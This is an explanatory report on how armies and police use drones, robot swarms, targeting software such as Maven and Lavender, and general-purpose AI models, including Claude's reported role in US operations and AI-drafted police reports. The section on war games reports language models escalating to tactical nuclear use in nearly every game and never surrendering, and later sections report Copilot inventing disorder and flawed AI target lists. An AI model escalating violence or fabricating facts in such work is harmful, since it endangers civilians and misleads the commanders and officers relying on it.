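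The best-known combat use of real swarming involves software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Defense One (2025) reported that by September 2025 the software let drones share data and mostly pilot themselves, so that ordinary soldiers could set the outline of a mission. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, analysts considered this the first known routine use of swarming in combat. A reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the bomber drones then coordinate their order of attack autonomously. Swarmer says that humans approve the strikes.

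The groups were small, however. A typical deployment had one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, with a crew of three: an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, the same ratio as with manual piloting. Swarmer had tested its software with up to 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100. Each additional drone adds messages to the shared radio network, and SAN reports that early missions overloaded it.

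A Ukrainian officer, Colonel Pavlenko, told Janes that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet". He defined swarming as coordinated strikes without an operator's involvement, so his statement is consistent with the reports about Swarmer, whose operators do take part. He also said that Russia had not achieved swarming and struggled to strike a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once. When Russia launches hundreds of drones at targets 200 kilometres away, they arrive at different times, giving defenders time to react. Russia's V2U drone appears to fly in coordinated groups, so Russia may have made progress since he spoke, or he may not have counted the V2U as swarming.

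Simpler group control is now saving labour at the front. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, had put five bomber drones under one pilot because of the manpower shortage. In November, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described a similar system for cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

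This method suits the limits of human attention. If a delivery takes 30 minutes and the operator flies only the last three, the fan-out is 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10 drones per operator. Because the drones leave one after another, they can also arrive one after another, so they don't have to wait for the operator. The ministry says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. It does not say how many drones each operator ran or whether the battalion also received more drones, so how much of the gain came from group control is unknown. The ministry also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is hard to accept because it says secure communications keep them on course.

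Combat reports thus support a figure of about five machines per operator for some bombing missions, far below the 100 in DARPA's trial. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor says that a person can step in to correct one drone but not a whole swarm. Designers must therefore plan in advance for lost links, navigation errors and faulty payloads, and the right response to each depends on the terrain, the enemy's position and the jamming. According to the newsletter, drones that can cooperate autonomously in this way are not yet widespread.

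### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces used ground robots and drones, but no infantry, to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. The assault showed that an army can attack without exposing its infantry, but it was not evidence of autonomy. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on the CSIS study, reports that people steered the ground robots by remote control throughout.

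In a 2026 speech to defence workers, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had, for the first time, captured an enemy position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russian soldiers surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties. The Decoder lists seven types of ground robot used in the operation, including the Ratel and the TerMIT. Together, these types completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or about 240 a day. The evidence for the capture is Zelenskyy's own statement, but the number of missions makes it plausible that Ukraine had enough robots and experience for such an attack.

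Both accounts omit the number of people supporting the machines, so neither operation shows how many soldiers, if any, robots can replace. A remotely steered ground robot needs a driver the whole time it moves. The driver can see little through a camera close to the ground, so drone pilots usually have to watch from above. Mechanics prepare the robots and repair those that return. Other soldiers bring batteries and ammunition forward and sometimes have to recover a robot stuck in mud.

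Holding the position takes more work. An armed robot can cover a path only as long as its battery and ammunition last. Someone must resupply it and clear its gun if it jams. Soldiers may also have to search dugouts and take charge of prisoners. The army therefore still needs infantry, but if they move in a day later, the robots have spared them the assault, which is often the deadliest part.

### How states are organising uncrewed forces

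Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of its military in 2024, and the United States is planning something similar. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities" and would both buy equipment and use it. Operators would work directly with engineers and companies, so that lessons from the field could change the next batch of drones. Hegseth cited Ukraine's ability to adapt as the model. He also announced new military careers in robotics, since a force with fewer pilots still needs people to plan missions and maintain the machines.

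The command does not yet exist. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare it. For the news site DefenseScoop, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers |
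| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers the command would have |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The memo directs the command to build cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which broadly means making the enemy spend more on each encounter than the United States does.

A new unified combatant command, which directs forces from several services, needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a similar command under a four-star general, Novelly (2026) reported in June in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. If no law passes, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so a more limited organisation could still start work.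 Funding is a separate obstacle, because the start-up money is to come from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service is also to set up its own component of the command. The Pentagon, now called the War Department, had already made swarms a priority. Its AI strategy lists AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents" among its seven lead projects.

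The US Air Force is developing larger machines, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. Its first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. Such aircraft can carry extra missiles or fly ahead with sensors, so the crewed jet can stay further from danger. Early plans assumed about two of these aircraft for each fighter. If each needed ten seconds of the fighter pilot's attention after every five minutes of flying on its own, two would take up about 6 percent of the pilot's time. But in an air battle they would probably need help when the pilot was busiest.

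China has similar projects, known mainly from official displays. In 2020 a Chinese state institute released film of a truck that launched small attack drones from 48 tubes. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of its GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The films are good evidence that the hardware exists and can fly, but they give little evidence of how many machines one person controls or whether a group could keep working together under jamming and fire.

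Russia has more combat experience than China and has set up its own Unmanned Systems Forces. Its small drones have advanced faster than its large ones. The manufacturer Sukhoi designed the S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy stealth drone, to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine, apparently because operators had lost control of the drone. The wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground.

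## General-purpose AI in intelligence, targeting and planning

Small models guide drones, but armed forces have adopted general-purpose AI mainly at headquarters, where officers read reports, choose targets and write plans. Some of this work leads to a strike, but the model produces only text or a list, which a person can read before anyone fires a weapon.

### Why headquarters came first

Armies collect far more material than their analysts can examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites this estimate. It also quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

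Most of this material is text or images, which a general-purpose model can process without new training for each task. A headquarters also has the power supply and data links that a large model needs, and its staff can wait 30 seconds for an answer.

People at headquarters can also, in principle, catch a model's mistakes. If a summary mentions a convoy that no report describes, an officer who looks for the source will find none. Omissions are harder to catch. If the summary leaves out the only report that a building has become a clinic, the officer would have to read all the reports to notice, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

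Many of the uses resemble ordinary office work. During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists sat with the staff of US Transportation Command and built prototypes of dozens of apps (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). In August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In October it began a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

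Secrecy slows this work down. A senior official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, so it needs its own secure computing power. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes another official, anonymously, who said they could do in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but the official gave specific reasons, such as being unable to use the portal's models inside the office inbox.

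### One target, from reports to strike

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main US targeting software. Its published functions show how a headquarters could process a hypothetical target, a mobile missile launcher.

A satellite photographs a long vehicle beside a warehouse. A vision model draws a box around the vehicle on an analyst's screen. The analyst asks a language model what else the files contain about the site. The language model finds an intercepted radio call and an informant's report, and drafts a summary. After the analyst confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, the system adds it to a target list and proposes a priority. A separate algorithm compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. A commander decides whether to attack and sends the order from the same system. After an attack, the language model can process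 the damage reports and draft a new target list.

| Step | What the software contributes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A vision model marks a long vehicle | Is it a launcher or a truck carrying pipes? |
| Identify | A language model gathers and summarises reports | Do the reports describe the same vehicle? |
| Track | The map shows later sightings | Is it still there, and have civilians arrived? |
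| Decide | Software proposes a priority, an aircraft and a weapon | Is the attack lawful and worth making? |
| Strike | The system sends the order to a unit | Has anything changed that should stop it? |
| Assess | A language model summarises damage reports | What did the weapon hit, and whom did it harm? |

A small error early in this process can look like a fact by the end. If the informant wrote "possible launcher" and the summary drops "possible", the commander sees a ranked target with a firm identification. If the radio call only repeated the informant's rumour, the summary seems to have two independent sources when it has one. A commander who checks only the final list cannot see either mistake.

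### What Maven has achieved

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Every regional command now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

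In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The hundredfold difference overstates the software's effect, because sensors and networks also improved in the two decades between. Exercises also lack a real enemy trying to hide. CSIS presents the comparison as one of efficiency and gives no rate of wrongly identified targets.

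CSIS reports an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold, but the official gave no method that would let others check the estimate.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping to make this possible. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), the technology chief of Palantir, which sells the system, calls the war the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles the United States had in range and how many Iranian sites its planners had studied beforehand.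 An AI-assisted headquarters can therefore support a very fast campaign, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the speed came from the software.

They also do not show whether the strikes were more accurate. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm. One of the article's cases is a 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said the three were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

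If the survivor's account is right, the software at Barisha worked as designed and found a real vehicle, but a person made the fatal mistake of judging the people inside to be a threat. Better detection gives a commander more objects to attack without establishing who is in them. But a rise in civilian deaths after an army adopts AI would not prove that the AI caused it, because the army may also have dropped more bombs or fought in more crowded places. Settling the dispute would require comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven in similar conditions.

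Outsiders may find such figures harder to get. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees Maven has a new name and website, and that experts want it to publish the kind of information it used to.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Claude is a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations that year, according to a federal appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Accounts differ on what Claude did in particular operations.

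In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Venezuela's defence ministry said the attack killed 83 people, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Sources also told Axios that the military had used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, but Axios could not confirm the model's precise role (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

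*Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, which neither confirms nor denies the reports. Claude was probably involved, since two news organisations had sources saying so. But it may have done anything from translating messages to summarising intelligence about the compound, and the public evidence does not connect it to any particular death.

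The evidence on Iran is stronger because it includes a named official. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in March Stanley discussed replacing the Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations. According to McNamee's summary of the Washington Post's sources, the military had embedded Claude in Maven, which was providing real-time targeting and prioritising targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists within minutes of reviewing the damage.

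In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes a more modest role for Claude. She said it worked like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because a chatbot that cannot fire a missile can still rank buildings on a target list. Its influence then depends on how often officers change the ranking it proposes, and the Pentagon has not published that figure.

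The Pentagon later removed Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Accounts differ on when it stopped using the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that, according to the BBC's sources, the military had used Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts may be right, because Claude was also in other classified systems, and Michael said that about a tenth of the classified work had yet to move.

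Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster, but speed and popularity are poor measures of accuracy. Kahn warns that when one model replaces another, experienced users who have learned which of the old model's answers to double-check may keep looking for the same errors while the new model makes different ones.

### Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

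The Israeli army's best-known targeting programs do a narrower job than a language model. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender assesses people. The main public account of Lavender is journalist Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants. The program then looked for similar features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. A lower threshold produced more targets and more mistakes. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

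One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. At that pace, a single officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers also said the army had checked a sample and found Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants. It is not known how many of them the army attacked.

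The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That statement about the rules and the officers' accounts of 20-second checks could both be true, because officers may not follow the rules carefully. The conflicting accounts of what Lavender does are harder to reconcile. The officers are anonymous, but all six had direct experience and gave detailed accounts. Their testimony is good evidence that some approvals were hasty, and weaker evidence of how common hasty approvals were across the army.

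Software explains only part of the harm they described. They said commanders permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. People set that limit, and it would have led to many civilian deaths even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

### Battle plans written by AI

Planning is a harder test for software than making lists, because the parts of a plan must work together. An aircraft assigned to a target needs enough fuel to reach it, a suitable weapon and, if enemy fighters are nearby, an escort. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments near Las Vegas, called DASH, to test whether software could write such plans. Companies and an Air Force team built the software. Military battle managers and the software received similar simulated problems, and evaluators judged whether their plans would work.

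The Air Force reported that in one round the human teams took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The software was up to 90 percent faster, which would mean about two minutes, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against the human teams as a whole. The figures do not separate language models from specialised planning programs.

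In another round, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but a general involved in the programme said that not all of the machine's plans were workable. Checking plans can use up the time that such software saves. If a planner needs five minutes to check each plan, ten plans take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human team took to write its own. The software saves the most time if it can also rule out plans that fail for simple reasons, such as a lack of fuel.

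The DASH trials give good evidence that software can draft tactical plans quickly, and that the best software can match or beat people on well-defined problems. In a real battle, however, the planner may have the wrong number of enemy aircraft, so a plan that is viable on paper may not fit the actual situation.

### Language models in war games

A crisis between states lacks the limits of a plan for a single battle, so researchers have had language models play national leaders to see whether the models tend to escalate.

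In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate early on. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, sometimes with little warning. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it. Developers have since replaced these models, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest.

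Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played as rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, sent a public signal and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever surrendered or gave in completely, even when losing. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare.

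These results are a reason not to give such a model authority in a nuclear crisis, though no government is known to have given one that authority. They are weaker evidence of what a model would recommend to a real commander. The games offered nuclear weapons as one move among many and no one died, so the models may have treated the crises as strategy games. Payne did not run the same games with human players, who also use nuclear weapons in some war games. Developers have released stronger models since, so even this study may not describe the models that armies use now.

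A staff officer is more likely to see a milder version of this problem. A model asked for five responses to a border incident may propose four that involve force, and the commander may choose the most moderate of the five and still escalate. The war games did not measure whether a model's proposals influence human decisions in this way.

### How much human approval is worth

All of these systems leave the final decision to people, at least formally. The US military stressed this about its use of AI in the Iran conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. How much protection this gives depends first on how long people have to review each target. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total. The table divides those minutes among the targets and also shows how many reviewers would be needed to spend half an hour on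 each.

| Targets per day | Time per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (the average in Iran) | 14 minutes | 21 |
| 1,000 (the first day in Iran) | 4.8 minutes | 63 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 625 |

Ten is an assumed number, and the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran. Planners can also examine an air base or a factory months before a war, so 1,000 strikes in a day may not require 1,000 reviews that day. Review time matters most for targets that software finds during the fighting. It also limits how far software can reduce staff. If all 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell did nothing but review 1,000 targets a day, they would have less than ten minutes for each.

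More time for review helps only if reviewers use it to check new information. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that human error, and probably not new technology, was to blame. If the maps were out of date, an officer could have spent an hour comparing the target with them and still approved it, but a recent satellite image might have quickly revealed the mistake.

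Reviewers must also be willing to disagree with the machine. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarises the conditions for meaningful control: a person must be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, intervene and answer for the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can keep reviewers from intervening even when they have a working veto.

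Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

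The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained targeting officer would make the same mistake. But its findings are still relevant to an army that introduces such software quickly. Maven gained about 50,000 users in less than nine months, and after a short course many of them may know just enough to trust it too readily.

An army could measure the problem by recording how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking carefully. To tell the two apart, supervisors could add known false targets to the list during exercises. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they would approve 50 wrong targets in every 1,000 proposals.

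## How police forces adopt drones, robots and general-purpose AI

Police forces are trying general-purpose AI mainly on paperwork, which takes up much of an officer's working day. They use other software to search surveillance data, and they send drones and robots to look at a scene before an officer arrives. Police still very rarely use these machines for deadly force.

### Police reports and case files

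American patrol officers write a report after most serious calls, and prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge someone. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes the first version. Software transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. A language model then drafts the narrative, which the officer must edit and confirm as accurate. Axon says the program can insert deliberate errors in a draft to make sure the officer reads it.

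The model uses only audio, so if a driver silently pushes a bag under the seat, the draft will omit it unless someone mentions it aloud. The microphone also picks up irrelevant sounds. In Heber City, Utah, a Disney film playing in the background led a draft to state that an officer had turned into a frog, according to OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026). Any reader would catch that mistake, but someone checking a draft quickly could easily miss a threat attributed to the wrong speaker.

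Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that users spent 82 percent less time on reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the program in Manchester, New Hampshire. The study randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the program and 43 to write as usual, timed 755 reports from opening to submission, and found no significant time saving. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

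| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| Without the longest 5 percent | 47 minutes | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour only | 30 minutes | No real change | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The first row was the planned test, but it is not very informative because a few reports stayed open so long that they hide any effect of the software. The second row is more useful because it shows that the software is unlikely to have saved more than about four minutes on ordinary reports. An 82 percent saving would have been 38 minutes.

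The trial covered one department and used GPT-4, an older model. Newer models write better, but the narrative is only part of a report. Officers must also check the draft and fill in separate fields for every witness, weapon and piece of property, and many already used templates for common offences. The digital-rights group EFF reported that Anchorage's police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because reviewing the drafts used up some of the time the software had saved.

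A later study, described by the civil-liberties group ACLU, tested whether the software improves reports, which could justify using it even if it saved no time. In the study, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with AI, and could not tell which were which. They rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall and less accurate. The accuracy gap would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. The evidence for this gap is moderate, because the researchers tested several qualities and one could differ by chance. The ratings also reflect how accurate a report seems to an experienced reader, which may not match how accurately it describes the events. Despite the lower accuracy ratings, the officers approved both kinds of report at the same rate, about 22 percent.

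Adoption continues anyway. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 500 agencies using Axon Assistant, a broader product that also translates conversations and answers questions about police policy. That is at most about 3 percent of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States. Each agency decides for itself, and about three quarters have fewer than 25 officers and therefore very few technical staff, according to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of users in that state and a prosecutor who urged caution. San Diego's police were still considering a purchase in October (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*).

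In August 2026 the head of Police.AI, the national centre for AI in policing, told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including preparing court statements. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) describes two cases behind the concern. West Midlands Police had used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting football fans, and Copilot described disorder at a match that never took place. In Derbyshire, a detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly having a chatbot write case paperwork to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions are under review. Police.AI is meanwhile piloting its own tools for preparing case files and plans to introduce them nationally in 2027.

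### Searching and joining surveillance data

Surveillance software can lead to force more directly than a report can, because officers may act on an alert within minutes. A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Searching the records from many cameras can show where a driver sleeps, works and worships. Palantir, which built the Pentagon's Maven system, supplies investigation software to 11 British forces, according to Statement's *British Policeman Fakes Evidence with AI*.

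London's police also use facial recognition from vans, as RUSI's *Police.AI* describes. The software converts each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. Even a low error rate produces many false alerts in a crowd. Suppose 10,000 people pass a van and two of them are wanted. If the software flags both, but also flags one innocent person in every 1,000, it raises about 12 alerts, about ten of them wrong. An officer who carefully compares the flagged person's face with the watchlist photo can dismiss most of the errors.

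An officer who expects a gun may not take that time. In Baltimore in October 2025, an AI camera mistook a bag of Doritos in a 17-year-old student's pocket for a gun. Police drew their weapons, forced him to his knees and handcuffed him before they found the bag, according to Fast Company's *False arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026). People decided how to respond to the camera's initial mistake.

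Forces have sometimes kept unreliable software for years. The campaign group Liberty reports that Avon and Somerset Police quietly dropped two programs that scored people's risk after finding the scores "inaccurate" and "not fit for operational use". Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* summarises a survey of British police AI by researchers at Northumbria University. The researchers want independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition. They warn that errors can grow when one system's output becomes the next one's input, as they can on a military target list. The 43 forces in England and Wales have been experimenting without common technical standards, which the law reform group JUSTICE likened to a "wild west" in *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025).

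### Drones sent ahead of officers

In a "drone as first responder" programme, police keep drones in docks around a city, often on the roofs of public buildings. When an emergency call comes in, a drone flies itself to the address. An operator at a desk works the camera, and officers can see the scene before they arrive. One operator can run several drones because the flight out needs little attention. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones can leave the city's three docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

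American aviation rules normally require pilots to keep their drones in sight, so police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly them out of sight. The FAA simplified the waiver process in April 2025. The new waivers cover flights up to 200 feet close to structures, or up to 400 feet for drones that can detect and avoid other aircraft (Unmanned Aerial Online, *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section*, 2026). Lipton's *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026) found from public records that more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received one by February 2026. The FAA had issued only 976 in the previous seven years. Some agencies with waivers have not started flying, so the number of active programmes is smaller.

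The departments themselves report good results. In Oceanside, California, a pilot programme halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026) reports that Orlando's police flew more than 900 drone missions between October 2025 and June 2026, which works out to three to four a day. A drone that arrives early can show that a reported rifle is an umbrella, or help officers find a burglar on a roof, but it cannot separate two people who are fighting. Response times also don't show whether the programmes reduce injuries or shootings. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without drones.

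Police use drones for more than the armed suspects and serious accidents they often cite to justify them. In Chula Vista, California, the first American city to run such a programme, many flights responded to calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music, according to an analysis that EFF cites. On the way to a call, the cameras can also see into backyards and windows. Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers, needed little extra software to make its drones read plates. The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* warns that such drones can follow a single vehicle across a city. A department that buys drones to reach emergencies faster therefore also acquires a mobile surveillance network, unless local rules limit how it stores and searches the footage.

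### Robots that enter buildings

Most police ground robots are designed for bomb disposal. An operator steers the robot remotely by camera and uses its arm to open doors or move objects. Police also use these robots in standoffs. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* reports that officers in Ohio used one to spray tear gas at a robbery suspect in 2014. In 2015, a robot brought a phone and a pizza to a man threatening suicide on an overpass in San Jose. Such robots keep officers out of danger and can give negotiators more time, but they cost too much for many departments. Two cities near Dallas paid between $160,000 and $280,000 per robot.

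Chinese police have also put robots and drones in public places. In 2016 a wheeled robot called AnBot began patrolling Shenzhen's airport with cameras and an electric-shock device under an operator's control. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Chinese state media showed drones with loudspeakers telling people to put on masks. In December 2024 a ball-shaped robot made by Logon Technology joined officers on patrol in Wenzhou, and its maker advertised attachments such as net launchers and tear gas. Singapore's police introduced two patrol robots at Changi Airport in 2023, with cameras, sirens, loudspeakers and a button that passers-by can press to speak to an officer. Manufacturers and state media choose what to publicise, and their accounts include little evidence on whether the robots prevent crime.

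### The Dallas robot bomb of 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police during a Dallas protest against police killings of Black men. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians, then barricaded himself inside El Centro College. Negotiators spoke to him by phone for hours. According to the police, he asked how many officers he had hit, said he wanted to kill more and claimed to have planted bombs.

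At about 2:30 in the morning, Police Chief David Brown asked his tactical team for a plan that would keep everyone else out of Johnson's line of fire, according to Lester (2018), in *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon*. The police later said they devised one in less than 20 minutes. They attached about a pound of C-4 explosive to the arm of a Remotec Andros, a tracked or wheeled bomb-disposal robot about the size of a lawnmower. An operator moved the robot behind a brick wall, with Johnson on the other side, and the police detonated the charge, killing him. The robot, which the department had bought in 2008 for $151,000, was left with only minor damage to its arm, according to True Crime News' *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper*.

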